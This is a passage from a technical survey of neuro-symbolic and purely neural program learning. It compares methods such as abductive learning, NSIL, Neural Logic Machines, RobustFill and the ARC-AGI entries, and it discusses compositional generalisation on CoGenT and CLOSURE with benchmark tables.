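| A-NeSI | 89.5% (0.02 s) | 77.1% (0.02 s) | 65.8% (0.03 s) | 70.2% (0.03 s) |

Scallop's accuracy varied by more than 20 points between runs, perhaps because a wrong proof early on can mislead the network. A-NeSI trains a second network to predict the result of the probability calculation, so its reasoning time hardly grows with N. But it needs longer training, and its developers reached 92.6% for N = 4 with 100 passes over the data. The table therefore shows each method's accuracy after a short training run. All the methods trained for longer at N = 8, which is why A-NeSI does better there than at N = 4.

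Reasoning can be stopped early, but accuracy falls sharply if it is stopped too soon. When the task was to judge whether a 4 × 4 grid of handwritten digits was a valid Sudoku, accuracy was near chance with 0.06 seconds of reasoning per grid, 82% with 0.07 seconds and 88% with 0.08. More time helped little.

Exact calculation sometimes takes little computation. When people add two long numbers column by column, only the carry, which is 0 or 1, passes from one column to the next. A program can calculate probabilities the same way, tracking just two cases per column. *EM-NeSy* (2026) does this with belief propagation, a method for passing probabilities along a chain, and handles numbers of 100 digits. DeepStochLog, a relative of DeepProbLog that compiles its proofs, failed at 15 digits. *Casper* (2026) tests numbers of up to 256 digits and also measures how often the predicted digits add up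 to the predicted answer. Few real tasks have this structure, so these lengths are a poor guide to how the methods would handle, say, a crowded photograph.

For small problems, exact probabilities may not be worth the extra time. The leaf task has only 120 combinations of shape, margin and texture. Valentin and colleagues got 80.8% with exact calculation and 79.6% with REINFORCE, which took about two thirds as long. DeepProbLog also calculates exactly but scored only 43.3%, so that gap probably comes from the training set-up or the implementation.

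### Working back from the right answer

Abduction avoids adding up all the explanations by looking for one good one. *Closed Loop Neural-Symbolic Learning* (2020) applies the idea to handwritten formulas, where the training data contain an image of the formula and its result. Suppose the image shows 3 + 5 × 2 with the result 13, and the network misreads the 2 as a 4:

1. The program evaluates 3 + 5 × 4 and gets 23, which is wrong.
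2. The search starts from the correct result. If the sum is 13 and its first part is 3, the product must be 10.
3. If the product is 10 and its first factor is 5, the other factor must be 2.
4. The system replaces the 4 with a 2 and trains the network on that image with the label "2", as if a person had supplied it.

Often several corrections to a single symbol would give the right answer. If the network reads 3 + 6 and the answer is 8, changing the 3 to a 2 works as well as changing the 6 to a 5. *Deciphering Raw Data in Neuro-Symbolic Learning with Provable Guarantees* (2023) compared four ways to handle this: picking a correction at random, picking by the network's probabilities, picking the one with the fewest changes, and averaging over all possible corrections. All four gave over 98% accuracy on two tasks with formulas of two or three symbols. Longer formulas have many more possible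 corrections, so the method could matter more there.

*Closed Loop Neural-Symbolic Learning* also shows that its search, when it can take several steps, samples each explanation in proportion to its probability. Averaged over many samples, the corrections would therefore update the network in the same way as DeepProbLog's exact calculation.

*Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2018) presents abductive learning, a method for a harder problem in which part of the program is also unknown. The training data are images of binary equations, each labelled correct or incorrect. The system is given the form of the equations, X + Y = Z, and the rule that calculation goes digit by digit with carrying. It has to learn what the four symbols look like and what "+" does to two digits.

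At the start, the network might read a correct equation of five symbols as 11111, which isn't an equation. The system then replaces some symbols with blanks, for example 1 _ 1 _ 1, and the logic program fills them in to make 1 + 1 = 1 and infers the rule that 1 and 1 give 1. The system retrains the network using the new reading as labels. The rule is wrong for binary addition, but the labels for "+" and "=" are right, so the network still improves.

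The system may blank out at most two symbols, since with more freedom it could explain almost anything. It also checks consistency on only 5 to 10 equations at a time, because checking the whole training set would take too long. A small sample can support a wrong rule, so the system saves 20 sets of rules and trains a final network to judge equations by which sets they satisfy.

Dai and colleagues trained the system on 1,200 equations of five to eight symbols and tested it on equations of up to 26 symbols. Its accuracy stayed above 80%. The accuracy of two neural networks trained on all the lengths fell towards chance as the equations got longer. All the systems did worse when arbitrary characters replaced familiar digits. The group later published the method as *Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning by Abductive Learning* (2019).

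More recent work tries to shorten the search. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) describes one such method, Abductive Reflection, which learns to locate the symbols that are probably wrong before the repair begins. *Adaptive Data-Knowledge Alignment in Genetic Perturbation Prediction* (2025) applies abductive learning beyond laboratory tasks, to genetics. A network learns from labelled data, then makes predictions for unlabelled data. The system revises the predictions that conflict with a knowledge base and retrains the network on the revised ones.

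### Learning the rules and the perception together

If the rules are also unknown, a wrong rule can produce wrong labels for the network, and an inaccurate network can produce wrong examples for learning the rules. Several systems learn both the rules and the network from final answers alone, and they differ mainly in how they represent the rules.

*Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2022) describes NSIL, which alternates between training a network and searching for logic rules. Given the current rules, NSIL trains the network to raise the probability of every combination of symbols that leads to the right answer, much as DeepProbLog does. It then measures how well the whole system works and uses the result to guide the next search for rules.

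Suppose the task is digit addition and the current, wrong rule gives 3 for the pairs (0, 4), (1, 2) and (2, 3). The system is right on only 5% of the examples whose answer is 3. NSIL divides the 95% error rate among the three pairs, so a new rule that still gives 3 for (0, 4) or (2, 3) gets a penalty of about 32. If the network reads images with the answer 3 as (1, 2) with 75% confidence, a new rule that doesn't give 3 for that pair gets a penalty of 75. The search picks the rules with the lowest total of length and penalties.

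Cunnington and colleagues trained NSIL on sequences of two to five handwritten digits labelled with their sums. It found the correct recursive rule for the sum. Its average error on sequences of 100 digits was 3.96, compared with 6.59 for Meta_Abd, an earlier system that combines abduction with rule learning. Having to learn the rule reduces accuracy little when there are enough data. On sums of two digits, NSIL and a system that was given the rule both scored 97.6% with 24,000 pairs. With 1,200 pairs, NSIL scored 87.8% and the other system 91.5%.

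NSIL needs a list of the possible symbols and of the relations its rules may use. In one task, the answer is the second digit if the first digit is even, and otherwise the second digit plus nine. The list included `even` and `plus_nine`, so the search only had to combine them into a rule. NSIL still found the right rule when the list contained many irrelevant relations, but the time it took rose from about eight minutes with five relations to 16 hours with all four arithmetic operations and every relation from `plus_one` to `plus_nine`.

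*Deep Symbolic Learning* (Daniele, Campari and colleagues, 2022) learns a table instead of searching for rules. The table has a row for each possible first symbol, a column for each possible second symbol, and an answer in each cell. The network picks one symbol for each image, and the system looks up the answer in the matching cell. Its confidence in the answer is the lowest of its confidences in the two symbols and the cell. If it is 0.8 sure of a 3, 0.9 sure of a 5, and 0.6 sure that the cell for 3 and 5 contains an 8, its confidence in the answer is 0.6. Training raises this number if the answer is right and lowers it if it is wrong, so each example changes only the least certain of the three choices.

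This system scored 98.8% on sums of two digits, while DeepProbLog, which was given the addition rule, scored 97.2%. It took about 48 seconds in total, with 50 passes over the data at 0.95 seconds each, while DeepProbLog took 367 seconds for the single pass it needed.

For longer numbers, Daniele and colleagues built column-by-column addition with a two-valued carry into the system, which then learned the tables for the digits and the carry perfectly. All its errors came from misreading digits. It got 64.1% of sums entirely right when adding two 15-digit numbers and none when adding two 1,000-digit numbers, although 96.5% of the digits in those longer answers were correct.

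The learned symbols have no fixed meaning. The system may assign every handwritten 7 to "symbol 2" and build its table with that label, without affecting the sums. A person reading the table needs some labelled digits to find out what each symbol stands for. However, the system doesn't need to be given the exact number of symbols. When Daniele and colleagues gave it 20 symbols instead of ten, and used a separate network for each image, it still scored 97.9%.

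*Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with three parts that learn from answers. A network recognises the symbols, a parser arranges them in a tree that fixes the order of calculation, and a program search finds a meaning for each symbol. The search starts from a few basic operations, such as zero, "add one", "subtract one", an equality test and "if". When the answer is wrong, the system uses abduction to look for a repair, which can be a different symbol, tree or meaning.

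On handwritten arithmetic, the system first learned the digits as counting, then addition and subtraction, and finally multiplication and division. Its program for x + y returns x if y is zero. Otherwise, it adds one to x, subtracts one from y and repeats.

The benchmark, HINT, has one training set and five test sets. The test sets measure systematic generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of parts that were each seen in training. The neural system in the comparison is a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

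| Test formulas | Transformer | Recursive Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training, new handwriting | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| New, similar length and values | 86.0% | 86.2% |
| Longer | 62.5% | 67.1% |
| Larger values | 10.9% | 83.2% |
| Longer, with larger values | 19.0% | 58.2% |
| Average | 53.1% | 76.0% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from formulas whose results are larger than any in training. A program that counts upwards can reach any number its running time allows, while the Transformer mostly failed on these larger results. The comparison doesn't include large pretrained models. With typed symbols instead of images, the Recursive Machine averaged 90.1%, so misread handwriting accounts for about 14 points of its errors. The most common confusion was between "(" and ")". Li, Zhu and colleagues expect harder tasks to slow training, because more noisy concepts mean more symbols, trees and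 programs to search.

The table lists what each method needs in advance and where its costs grow.

| Method | Known in advance | Learned | What limits scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | the possible symbols and the rules, or a program with gaps | perception, the gaps, and probabilities in the rules | compiling all the proofs |
| Scallop | the possible symbols and the rules | perception | the number of proofs it must keep for good training |
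| DPNL | the possible symbols and the program | perception | readings that stay undecided until late in the search |
| Abductive learning | the possible symbols and most of the rules | perception and the missing rules | the search for symbols to change |
| NSIL | the possible symbols and the relations that rules may use | perception and logic rules | the number of possible rules |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | a maximum number of symbols and the layout of the tables | perception and the tables | table size, which multiplies with every extra input |
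| Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine | a few basic operations | perception, parsing and the meaning of each symbol | the combined search over symbols, trees and programs |

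## What does a purely neural program learner do instead?

Systems that learn their own rules, such as NSIL and Deep Symbolic Learning, still produce a few logic rules or a table that a person can read. A purely neural program learner produces nothing like this, because its procedure exists only as numbers inside a network.

Researchers have built purely neural program learners in two ways. One is to train a network on a single task, such as sorting, until its weights encode the procedure. The other is to train a network on a huge number of tasks, then give it a few examples of a new task along with a new input. The procedure for the new task then exists only in the network's activations while it computes the answer.

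### One network for one task

Many early single-task networks imitated parts of a computer. The Neural Turing Machine of 2014, for example, has an external memory. The network reads a weighted average of all the memory cells instead of choosing one, so gradient descent can train the whole system. It learned simple procedures such as copying and sorting.

In 2016, Parisotto and colleagues listed three limits of such networks: they take a lot of computation and are hard to train, each new task needs a new network, and it is hard to interpret what a network has learned or verify that it is correct. A person can read a sorting program and work out that it sorts every list, but can only test a sorting network on many lists and count the failures.

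Parisotto and colleagues were arguing for their own system, which writes programs, but the three limits they described were real. Neural Logic Machines, a later single-task design, still has all three. Networks trained on short inputs usually fail on longer ones, but Neural Logic Machines overcomes this weakness.

### Neural Logic Machines

*Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2019) describes a network whose wiring follows the form of logical rules. It takes a set of objects with their properties and relations, stored as tables of numbers between 0 and 1. A property such as "is the ground" needs one number per object, while a relation such as "is directly under" needs one per ordered pair of different objects, or 20 numbers for five objects. Some versions also have tables for groups of three objects.

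Each layer reads these tables and produces new ones, containing properties and relations that nobody has named. To compute the new values for an object or a pair, a layer takes three steps:

1. It collects the current values for that object or pair, including the relation in both directions.
2. It brings in values from the tables for smaller and larger groups. A property of one object is simply copied to every pair that includes it. To turn a relation into a property of one object, the layer takes the largest and the smallest value over all possible partners. The largest stands for "there exists a partner such that", and the smallest for "for all partners".
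3. It feeds everything into a small network, which outputs the new values.

Each layer applies one small network to every object and another to every pair of objects. The number of weights therefore doesn't depend on the number of objects, so a trained machine can run on 50 objects even if it was trained on at most 12.

For example, a scene might have three objects: the ground, a block A on the ground, and a block B on top of A. The input has one property, ground(x), and one relation, under(x, y), which is 1 if y rests directly on x.

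| x | under(x, ground) | under(x, A) | under(x, B) | Largest | Smallest | ground(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | – | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "Largest" column shows whether anything rests on x. The small network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies σ, the function that NS-CL uses to turn any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose that training has found these weights, which are invented for the example:

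movable(x) = σ(5 − 10 · ground(x) − 10 · largest(x))

placeable(x) = σ(5 + 10 · ground(x) − 10 · largest(x))

| x | movable(x) | placeable(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | σ(−15) ≈ 0.00 | σ(5) ≈ 0.99 |
| A | σ(−5) ≈ 0.01 | σ(−5) ≈ 0.01 |
| B | σ(5) ≈ 0.99 | σ(5) ≈ 0.99 |

So B is the only block that can move, and a block can go on the ground or on B. The next layer can copy these properties to each pair (x, y) and compute σ(10 · movable(x) + 10 · placeable(y) − 15), which is about 0.99 for moving B to the ground and about 0.01 or less for every other move. The weights would be the same with 50 blocks, but the maximum would run over more partners.

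The largest value, like the minimum in NS-CL, is only a rough substitute for a probability. If two blocks each have an independent 50% chance of resting on x, the largest value is 0.5, but the chance that at least one rests there is 0.75.

### How far the machines generalise

Dong and colleagues trained the machines with REINFORCE on three tasks that take many steps. For sorting, the machine picks two numbers to swap. For path finding, it picks the next node on a route through a graph. For blocks world, it moves blocks one at a time until they match a target arrangement. In every task, the machine earns a reward of 1 for finishing within a limit and loses 0.01 for each move.

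Training follows a curriculum of lessons with more and more objects. A machine must pass an exam to move to the next lesson, and the final exam requires a perfect score. After training, Dong and colleagues tested the machines on problems with 10 and 50 objects.

| Task | Objects in training | Solved with 10 objects | Solved with 50 objects | Average moves with 50 objects | Runs that passed the final exam |
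|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 4 to 10 | 100% | 100% | 45 | 10 of 10 |
| Path finding | 3 to 12 | 100% | 100% | 4 | 6 of 10 |
| Blocks world | 2 to 12 | 100% | 100% | 84 | 4 of 10 |

The sorting result is less impressive because the input already contains the comparison of every pair of numbers, and repeatedly swapping any out-of-order pair would eventually sort the list. A Memory Network, a neural network that looks up facts in a stored list, also sorted 90% of the 50-number lists, though it took about 987 swaps on average.

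In path finding, the test graphs were larger than the training graphs, but their routes had at most four steps, compared with five in training. This suits the machine because its number of layers is fixed in advance, which limits how many steps of deduction it can make.

Blocks world is the best evidence for the design. The Memory Network never completed a single blocks problem, even with ten blocks.

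The last column shows how hard the machines are to train. The ten runs for each task differed only in their random starting point, and more than half of them failed on blocks world. Recognising a maternal great-uncle was even harder. Only 20% of runs learned to do it, rising to 50% when the training families were larger. A failed run is easy to spot because it fails its exam, so it wastes computing time but doesn't lead to wrong answers later.

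Checking a machine that has passed is harder. Dong and colleagues can't read its rules, so they tested one blocks-world machine on 100,000 random problems. It solved all of them, which gave them 99.7% confidence that its accuracy is at least 99.98%. This is strong evidence for problems like those in the test, but it proves nothing about other kinds.

Learning readable rules was harder to scale at the time. Dong and colleagues tried ∂ILP, which learns explicit logic rules by gradient descent. It matched their machine's perfect scores on family trees and most of the graph tasks, but ran out of memory on a rule that needed relations among three objects. It could not scale to sorting, path finding or blocks world.

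Dong and colleagues call the design neural-symbolic because its tables and its use of minimum and maximum imitate logic, while Manhaeve and colleagues class it as inducing programs "in a purely neural way". The second label fits better here, because the machine has no executor and no code. Dong and colleagues note that the learned rules stay hidden in the weights, and they leave extracting readable ones to future work.

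### Writing the program or predicting the answer

The need for a separate network per task was the easiest of the three limits to remove. *RobustFill* (Devlin, Uesato et al., 2017) trained one network to handle any FlashFill-style string-editing task, given a few examples. It also compared two nearly identical networks. One writes a program in a DSL, which software then runs on the new inputs. The other does purely neural program induction, predicting each output directly, one character at a time.

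Both networks trained on random programs from the DSL and made-up strings that fit them. The test was 205 real tasks from Excel users. For each task, the network received four examples and had to produce six more outputs, all exactly right.

The program writer solved 81% of the tasks and the direct predictor 53%. But the writer could propose up to 100 programs. The software ran each one on the four examples, discarded those that gave a wrong output, and kept the most probable of the rest. When the writer could propose only one program, it did about as well as the direct predictor.

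So the advantage came from checking. A program can be run to see whether it reproduces the four examples, whereas a predicted string can't be tested until someone knows the right answer. Considering more candidate strings did not help the direct predictor, because it had no way to choose among them. But checking is useful only if the network proposes a right program at some point. The network that went straight from drawings to programs could also sample many candidates, and it still failed on most drawings.

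The two networks also fail differently. A wrong program tends to get every output wrong, and fewer than 10% of the program writer's tasks were partly right. The direct predictor handles each output separately, and 33% of its tasks were partly right. When Devlin and colleagues counted individual outputs instead of whole tasks, the program writer's lead shrank from 28 percentage points to about 10. They suggest that a program would suit someone filling in a whole spreadsheet column, while direct prediction might work better for software that suggests one cell at a time.

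Their best program writer, with a stronger network and 1,000 candidates, reached 92%, the same as the FlashFill version in Excel. FlashFill's developers had built it on those same tasks, so its score probably overstates its ability. One or two typos in the examples were enough to break FlashFill, while both neural networks lost only about two percentage points per typo. The program writer could tolerate typos because Devlin and colleagues let it choose the program whose outputs came closest to the examples, instead of requiring an exact match.

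### The same comparison on grid puzzles

String editing suits programs well, so it may favour the program writer. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, is a more varied test. Each puzzle shows two or more pairs of coloured grids and has its own rule for turning the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has two attempts to produce the output for a new grid. The rules involve ideas such as symmetry, counting, gravity and objects that hide one another. People find most of the puzzles easy. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, followed in 2025.

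According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report on the newest version of the ARC test, the winner of the first contest in 2020 solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. That approach dominated for three years, until direct predictors started to work. *ARC Prize 2024* found that the two approaches solved noticeably different puzzles. The best single systems of either kind scored around 40% in 2024, and all the top scores came from combining the two.

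In 2024, Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on ARC. They made 400,000 training puzzles, mostly by having a language model vary and combine 160 human-written programs. They trained one copy of an eight-billion-parameter language model to write a Python program for a puzzle and another to predict the output grid. On 400 public validation puzzles, the program-writing model solved 38% and the grid-predicting model solved 43%. A combined system, which used the predicted grid only when no program reproduced all the examples, solved 56.75%. The average person solves about 60%.

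Combining any two models usually helps a little, because they make different random mistakes. Li and colleagues ruled this out as the main explanation by training many copies of each kind of model from different random starting points. Copies of the same kind solved much the same puzzles, unlike copies of different kinds.

The same division between precise computation and perception appeared on a second set of puzzles, each testing a single idea. Programs did better at counting, while direct prediction did better at judging whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. Direct prediction did better overall on this set, where combining steps does not help.

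Programs had two other weaknesses. About 9% of the programs that reproduced every example were spurious, meaning they still gave the wrong test grid. The approach also needs many attempts, and the 38% score took 20,000 sampled programs per puzzle. On the contest's hidden puzzles, with only a few hundred samples, the program writer solved 4% and the direct predictor solved 18%.

### Small networks and large ones, 2025 to 2026

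*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top three entries in the next contest scored 24%, 17% and 13% on ARC-AGI-2, and that all three mainly predicted grids directly. The winner, a team from Nvidia called NVARC, trained a four-billion-parameter model on many synthetic puzzles. It also used test-time training, in which the network trains briefly on a puzzle's own examples before it answers.

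Chollet and colleagues describe test-time training as turning the weights into a program for that one puzzle, which in effect brings back one network per task. This is practical because the network has already learned a lot from other puzzles, so adapting it takes little computation. The winning entry cost about 20 cents per puzzle.

Some researchers have gone further and dropped pretraining on large collections of text and code. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only seven million parameters. It starts with a rough answer grid and a set of internal notes. In each of up to 16 steps, the same two-layer network revises the notes several times and then the answer. Training corrects the answer after every step, so the network learns to improve whatever grid it currently has. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, the original puzzles, and 8%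 on ARC-AGI-2. An earlier, more complicated design with 27 million parameters scored 40% and 5%.

The recursion may not explain this result. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained an ordinary small Transformer from scratch in an hour and a half and scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC is even smaller, with 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, looking for the shortest description of the grids. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

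Systems that write programs also changed in 2025, mainly by revising programs instead of sampling each one afresh. One system from that year's contest evolved Python programs while building a library of useful functions. Another, SOAR, trained a language model on records of its own searches, which improved the ARC-AGI-1 results of open models by up to 52%.

Scores rose much more in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. The contest's systems ran offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. In this entry, several agents running the same large language model each write and test programs for a puzzle in a separate workspace. A further step inspects their solutions and revises the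 output grids.

| System | What it produces | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, program writer (2024) | Python program | 38% | – |
| Li and colleagues, direct predictor (2024) | grid | 43% | – |
| Li and colleagues, both combined (2024) | program, or else a grid | 57% | – |
| CompressARC (2025) | grid | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | grid | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's small Transformer | grid | 44% | 7% |
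| NVARC (2025) | grid | – | 24% |
| Frieder's agents (2026) | programs, then revised grids | – | 87% |

Some of these scores come from public puzzles and others from hidden ones, so small differences mean little. The gap between NVARC and Frieder's agents is too large to be explained by the different puzzles, but it doesn't show that writing programs works better than prediction. Frieder's language model has 176 billion parameters, over 40 times as many as NVARC's, and Frieder credits many design and training choices rather than a single one.

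Combining different solvers has also continued to help. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, lists an ensemble of different models that scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2. It cost about $11 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1 and $39 on ARC-AGI-2, far more than the contest allows.

### A language that the network invents

Li and colleagues concluded that neither code nor a network alone was enough for ARC, and suggested using programs whose basic operations are neural. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* describes a design of roughly this kind, the Neural Language Interpreter (NLI), whose programs are in a language that nobody designs.

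NLI has a vocabulary of 512 tokens that mean nothing at first. One network takes the examples of a task and proposes a program, which is a sequence of these tokens. A second network, the interpreter, applies the tokens to the input one at a time, with the same weights at each step, so the program can be longer than any in training. Both networks learn together from input-output examples, without seeing a correct program. A small penalty for using many different tokens encourages reuse.

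During training, the interpreter receives a blend of tokens instead of a single chosen token. The blend is based on the tokens' scores with random noise added, and it gets closer to a single token as training goes on. Because the interpreter is also a network, gradients can flow back through the whole program.

This also lets NLI check its programs. For a new task, it takes the first proposal, makes many random variations, and improves each by gradient steps to better reproduce the examples. The developers compared NLI with other neural methods on lists of 20 numbers.

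| Test | Training | Testing | NLI with search | NLI without search | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer shifts | shift a list by 1 to 5 places | shift by 6 to 10 | 99% | 0% | 3% |
| Shorter shifts | shift by 7 to 9 | shift by 1 to 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Combinations | one operation at a time | two or more operations | 91% | 17% | 29% |

Without the search, NLI was no better than the others, which is similar to the RobustFill result. But checking against the examples isn't enough. Test-time training also adjusts a network until it fits the examples, and it scored 0% on longer shifts and 14% on combinations. NLI's programs consist of separate, reusable steps, which a general change to the weights doesn't produce. Removing either the separate tokens or the step-by-step execution reduced accuracy on new tasks from 97% to between 1% and 5%.

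In the shifting task, token 231 came to shift a list by one place and token 476 by two. The program for a shift of four is 231 476 231. The program for a shift of eight, which never occurred in training, uses token 231 four times and token 476 twice. As with the unnamed symbols of Deep Symbolic Learning, a person has to discover what the tokens mean, here by running each one and observing the result. These programs are more readable than a set of weights, but a network still carries out every step, so nobody can prove that token 231 always shifts by exactly one.

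On DeepCoder, a benchmark of short list-processing programs, NLI did about as well as a system trained on the correct programs. Compared with a similar network that represents each program as continuous numbers instead of tokens, NLI did better on longer programs and new mixtures of operations, but worse when familiar operations came in a new order or had to do something slightly different.

The language is also limited. Programs can't branch, and a token can't take a number as an argument, so there is no general "add k". The search also takes a lot of compute. For the combinations test, it started from 8,192 variations of the first proposal and took 100 gradient steps from each.

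## Where do the split systems generalise, and where do they fail?

NLI could shift a list further than in any training example by combining two tokens it had already learned, which is a case of systematic generalisation. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2024) links this ability to research on how the human mind works, and gives the example of a model that has learned "red" and "car" separately and should then understand "red car". The survey also lists other abilities, such as handling synonyms and inputs longer than any in training.

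How well a split system generalises depends mostly on which component has to handle something unfamiliar: the vision network, the question parser or the executor. A hand-written `filter_color[red]` in the executor works on any list of objects, including lists unlike those in training. The vision network and the parser learn from examples, so they offer no such guarantee. Most of the evidence comes from variants of CLEVR, because its generator lets researchers control exactly what is new.

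### New colours on familiar shapes

CoGenT, a companion dataset to CLEVR, changes which colours cubes and cylinders can have between its two splits. In split A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. Split B swaps the two sets of colours. Spheres can have any colour in both. A system trains on the 70,000 images of split A and then answers questions about both splits.

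The table shows the results Yi and colleagues reported. FiLM is a purely neural system that uses the question to set multipliers and offsets inside an image network. The last two columns show accuracy after further training that included pictures from split B.

| System | Split A | Split B | A, after further training | B, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEP | 96.6% | 73.7% | 76.1% | 92.7% |
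| FiLM | 98.3% | 78.8% | 81.1% | 96.9% |
| TbD | 98.8% | 75.4% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| NS-VQA | 99.8% | 63.9% | 64.9% | 98.9% |
| NS-VQA, further training on both splits | 99.8% | 63.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| NS-VQA, greyscale shape network | 99.6% | 98.4% | – | – |
| NS-VQA, vision trained on ordinary CLEVR pictures | 99.8% | 99.7% | – | – |

NS-VQA, the only system here with a symbolic executor, did worst on split B. Yi and colleagues traced the problem to the attribute-recognition network, which had learned to identify shapes by colour. This works in split A, where any red object that isn't a sphere is a cylinder. In split B, the network enters a red cube in the table as a cylinder, and the executor computes the answer from the wrong table. Questions that don't depend on telling cubes from cylinders are unaffected, which is probably why the score didn't fall further.

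The detector's design may also matter. NS-VQA's detector had 48 object classes on CLEVR, but split A contains examples of only 32 of them, so a detector of that kind trained on split A would have no examples of red metal cubes, for instance.

After further training on 1,000 labelled pictures from split B alone, NS-VQA scored 98.9% on B but fell to 64.9% on split A, apparently because the network had replaced one colour rule with the opposite one. Training on those 1,000 pictures together with 4,000 from A corrected the errors on both splits. The neural systems in the table were further trained on 3,000 pictures and 30,000 questions from split B, whereas NS-VQA needed no new questions because only its vision component had to change.

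The greyscale version is the most informative. Yi and colleagues trained a separate shape network on pictures without colour, so it had to learn shape from outlines and shading. Accuracy on split B, which the network never saw in training, rose from 63.9% to 98.4%. The last row confirms that the fault lay in the vision networks. A question parser trained only on split A lost almost no accuracy on split B when the vision networks were trained on ordinary CLEVR pictures, in which every combination of shape and colour occurs.

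The greyscale fix relies on a person knowing that shape does not depend on colour. If split A had tied shape to size, removing the colour would not have helped. The split design still made the fault easy to find and repair, since the team could replace one network and leave the rest unchanged.

Mao and colleagues found that NS-CL also classified shapes by colour when it learned its concepts directly from split A. They got 98.8% on split A and 98.9% on split B by training the attribute networks beforehand and freezing them, so that only the concept vectors and the parser learned from split A. A pretrained ShapeOf network already separates shape from colour, which is the hardest part of the test, so the 98.9% is good evidence that the concept vectors recombine but weak evidence that NS-CL can learn to separate shape from colour when the two are correlated in the training pictures.

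Later systems without this help did much worse. Kamali and colleagues reported 78.8% on split B for NeSyCoCo, the same as FiLM's score in 2018. LEFT, the general-purpose successor to NS-CL, got 76.2%, and so did MDETR, a purely neural model pretrained on 1.3 million pairs of images and text. All three later systems scored above 99% on split A.

The best result from answers alone comes from a purely neural model. Du, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA*, describe a Transformer called DEAL, which scored 88.2%. Two additions to its training make the difference:

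- It alters all of an input's concept features except one, re-encodes them, and penalises any change in the one left alone. This discourages the feature for "cube" from carrying information about colour.
- It swaps some features during training, as if turning a red cube into a yellow one, and requires the answer to change accordingly. The model therefore meets combinations that no training picture contains.

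Without either addition, the same network scored 84.3%. The swaps alone raised this to 87.1%, and separating the features alone raised it to 85.2%. DEAL still has an 11-point gap between the splits, which fits the conclusion of the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) that such methods reduce but do not eliminate the failures on CoGenT.

### New questions from familiar phrases

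CoGenT changes the pictures but keeps the same kinds of question. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) instead keeps CLEVR's pictures and builds new questions from CLEVR's own phrases.

CLEVR questions identify objects in several ways, including by position ("the cube left of the sphere") and by a shared property ("the cube that is the same size as the sphere"). Spatial phrases appear in almost every kind of question, but matching phrases appear in only a few. For example, a matching phrase never appears in a question that compares two objects, and is never joined to another phrase with "and" or "or". Bahdanau and colleagues found seven places where replacing a spatial phrase with a matching one gives a sensible question that CLEVR's generator would never produce. They built a test of 3,600 questions for each.

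One of the new questions asks for the colour of an object that stands left of the red cylinder and matches the red cube in size. The correct program has two branches:

- `scene`, `filter_color[red]`, `filter_shape[cylinder]`, `unique`, `relate_left`
- `scene`, `filter_color[red]`, `filter_shape[cube]`, `unique`, `same_size`

The operation `intersect` keeps the objects found by both branches, and `unique` and `query_color` then give the answer. Every operation in this program occurs in CLEVR, but CLEVR uses `intersect` only to combine two spatial relations. This makes no difference to the executor, because `intersect` takes any two lists of objects. The parser, however, has to output `same_size` where its training examples always had a spatial relation.

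The parser was the only part of NS-VQA trained in this experiment, so NS-VQA's errors can't come from vision. The parser was trained on all 700,000 of CLEVR's programs. The table compares NS-VQA with MAC, which is purely neural. The last two columns show accuracy after training on 252 of the new questions, 36 from each test, with answers but no programs.

| Where the matching phrase appears | NS-VQA | MAC | NS-VQA, 252 examples | MAC, 252 examples |
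|---|---|---|---|---|
| around a spatial phrase | 98.3% | 99.0% | 100% | 99.0% |
| inside a spatial phrase | 97.3% | 76.8% | 99.9% | 95.6% |
| in a comparison | 96.1% | 65.3% | 100% | 80.7% |
| in a comparison with a spatial phrase | 95.4% | 66.2% | 99.8% | 83.3% |
| joined to a spatial phrase by "and" | 33.3% | 63.7% | 51.2% | 93.0% |
| in one half of an "or" | 69.5% | 75.2% | 99.8% | 91.3% |
| in an "or" with a spatial phrase | 50.4% | 70.4% | 99.5% | 88.4% |

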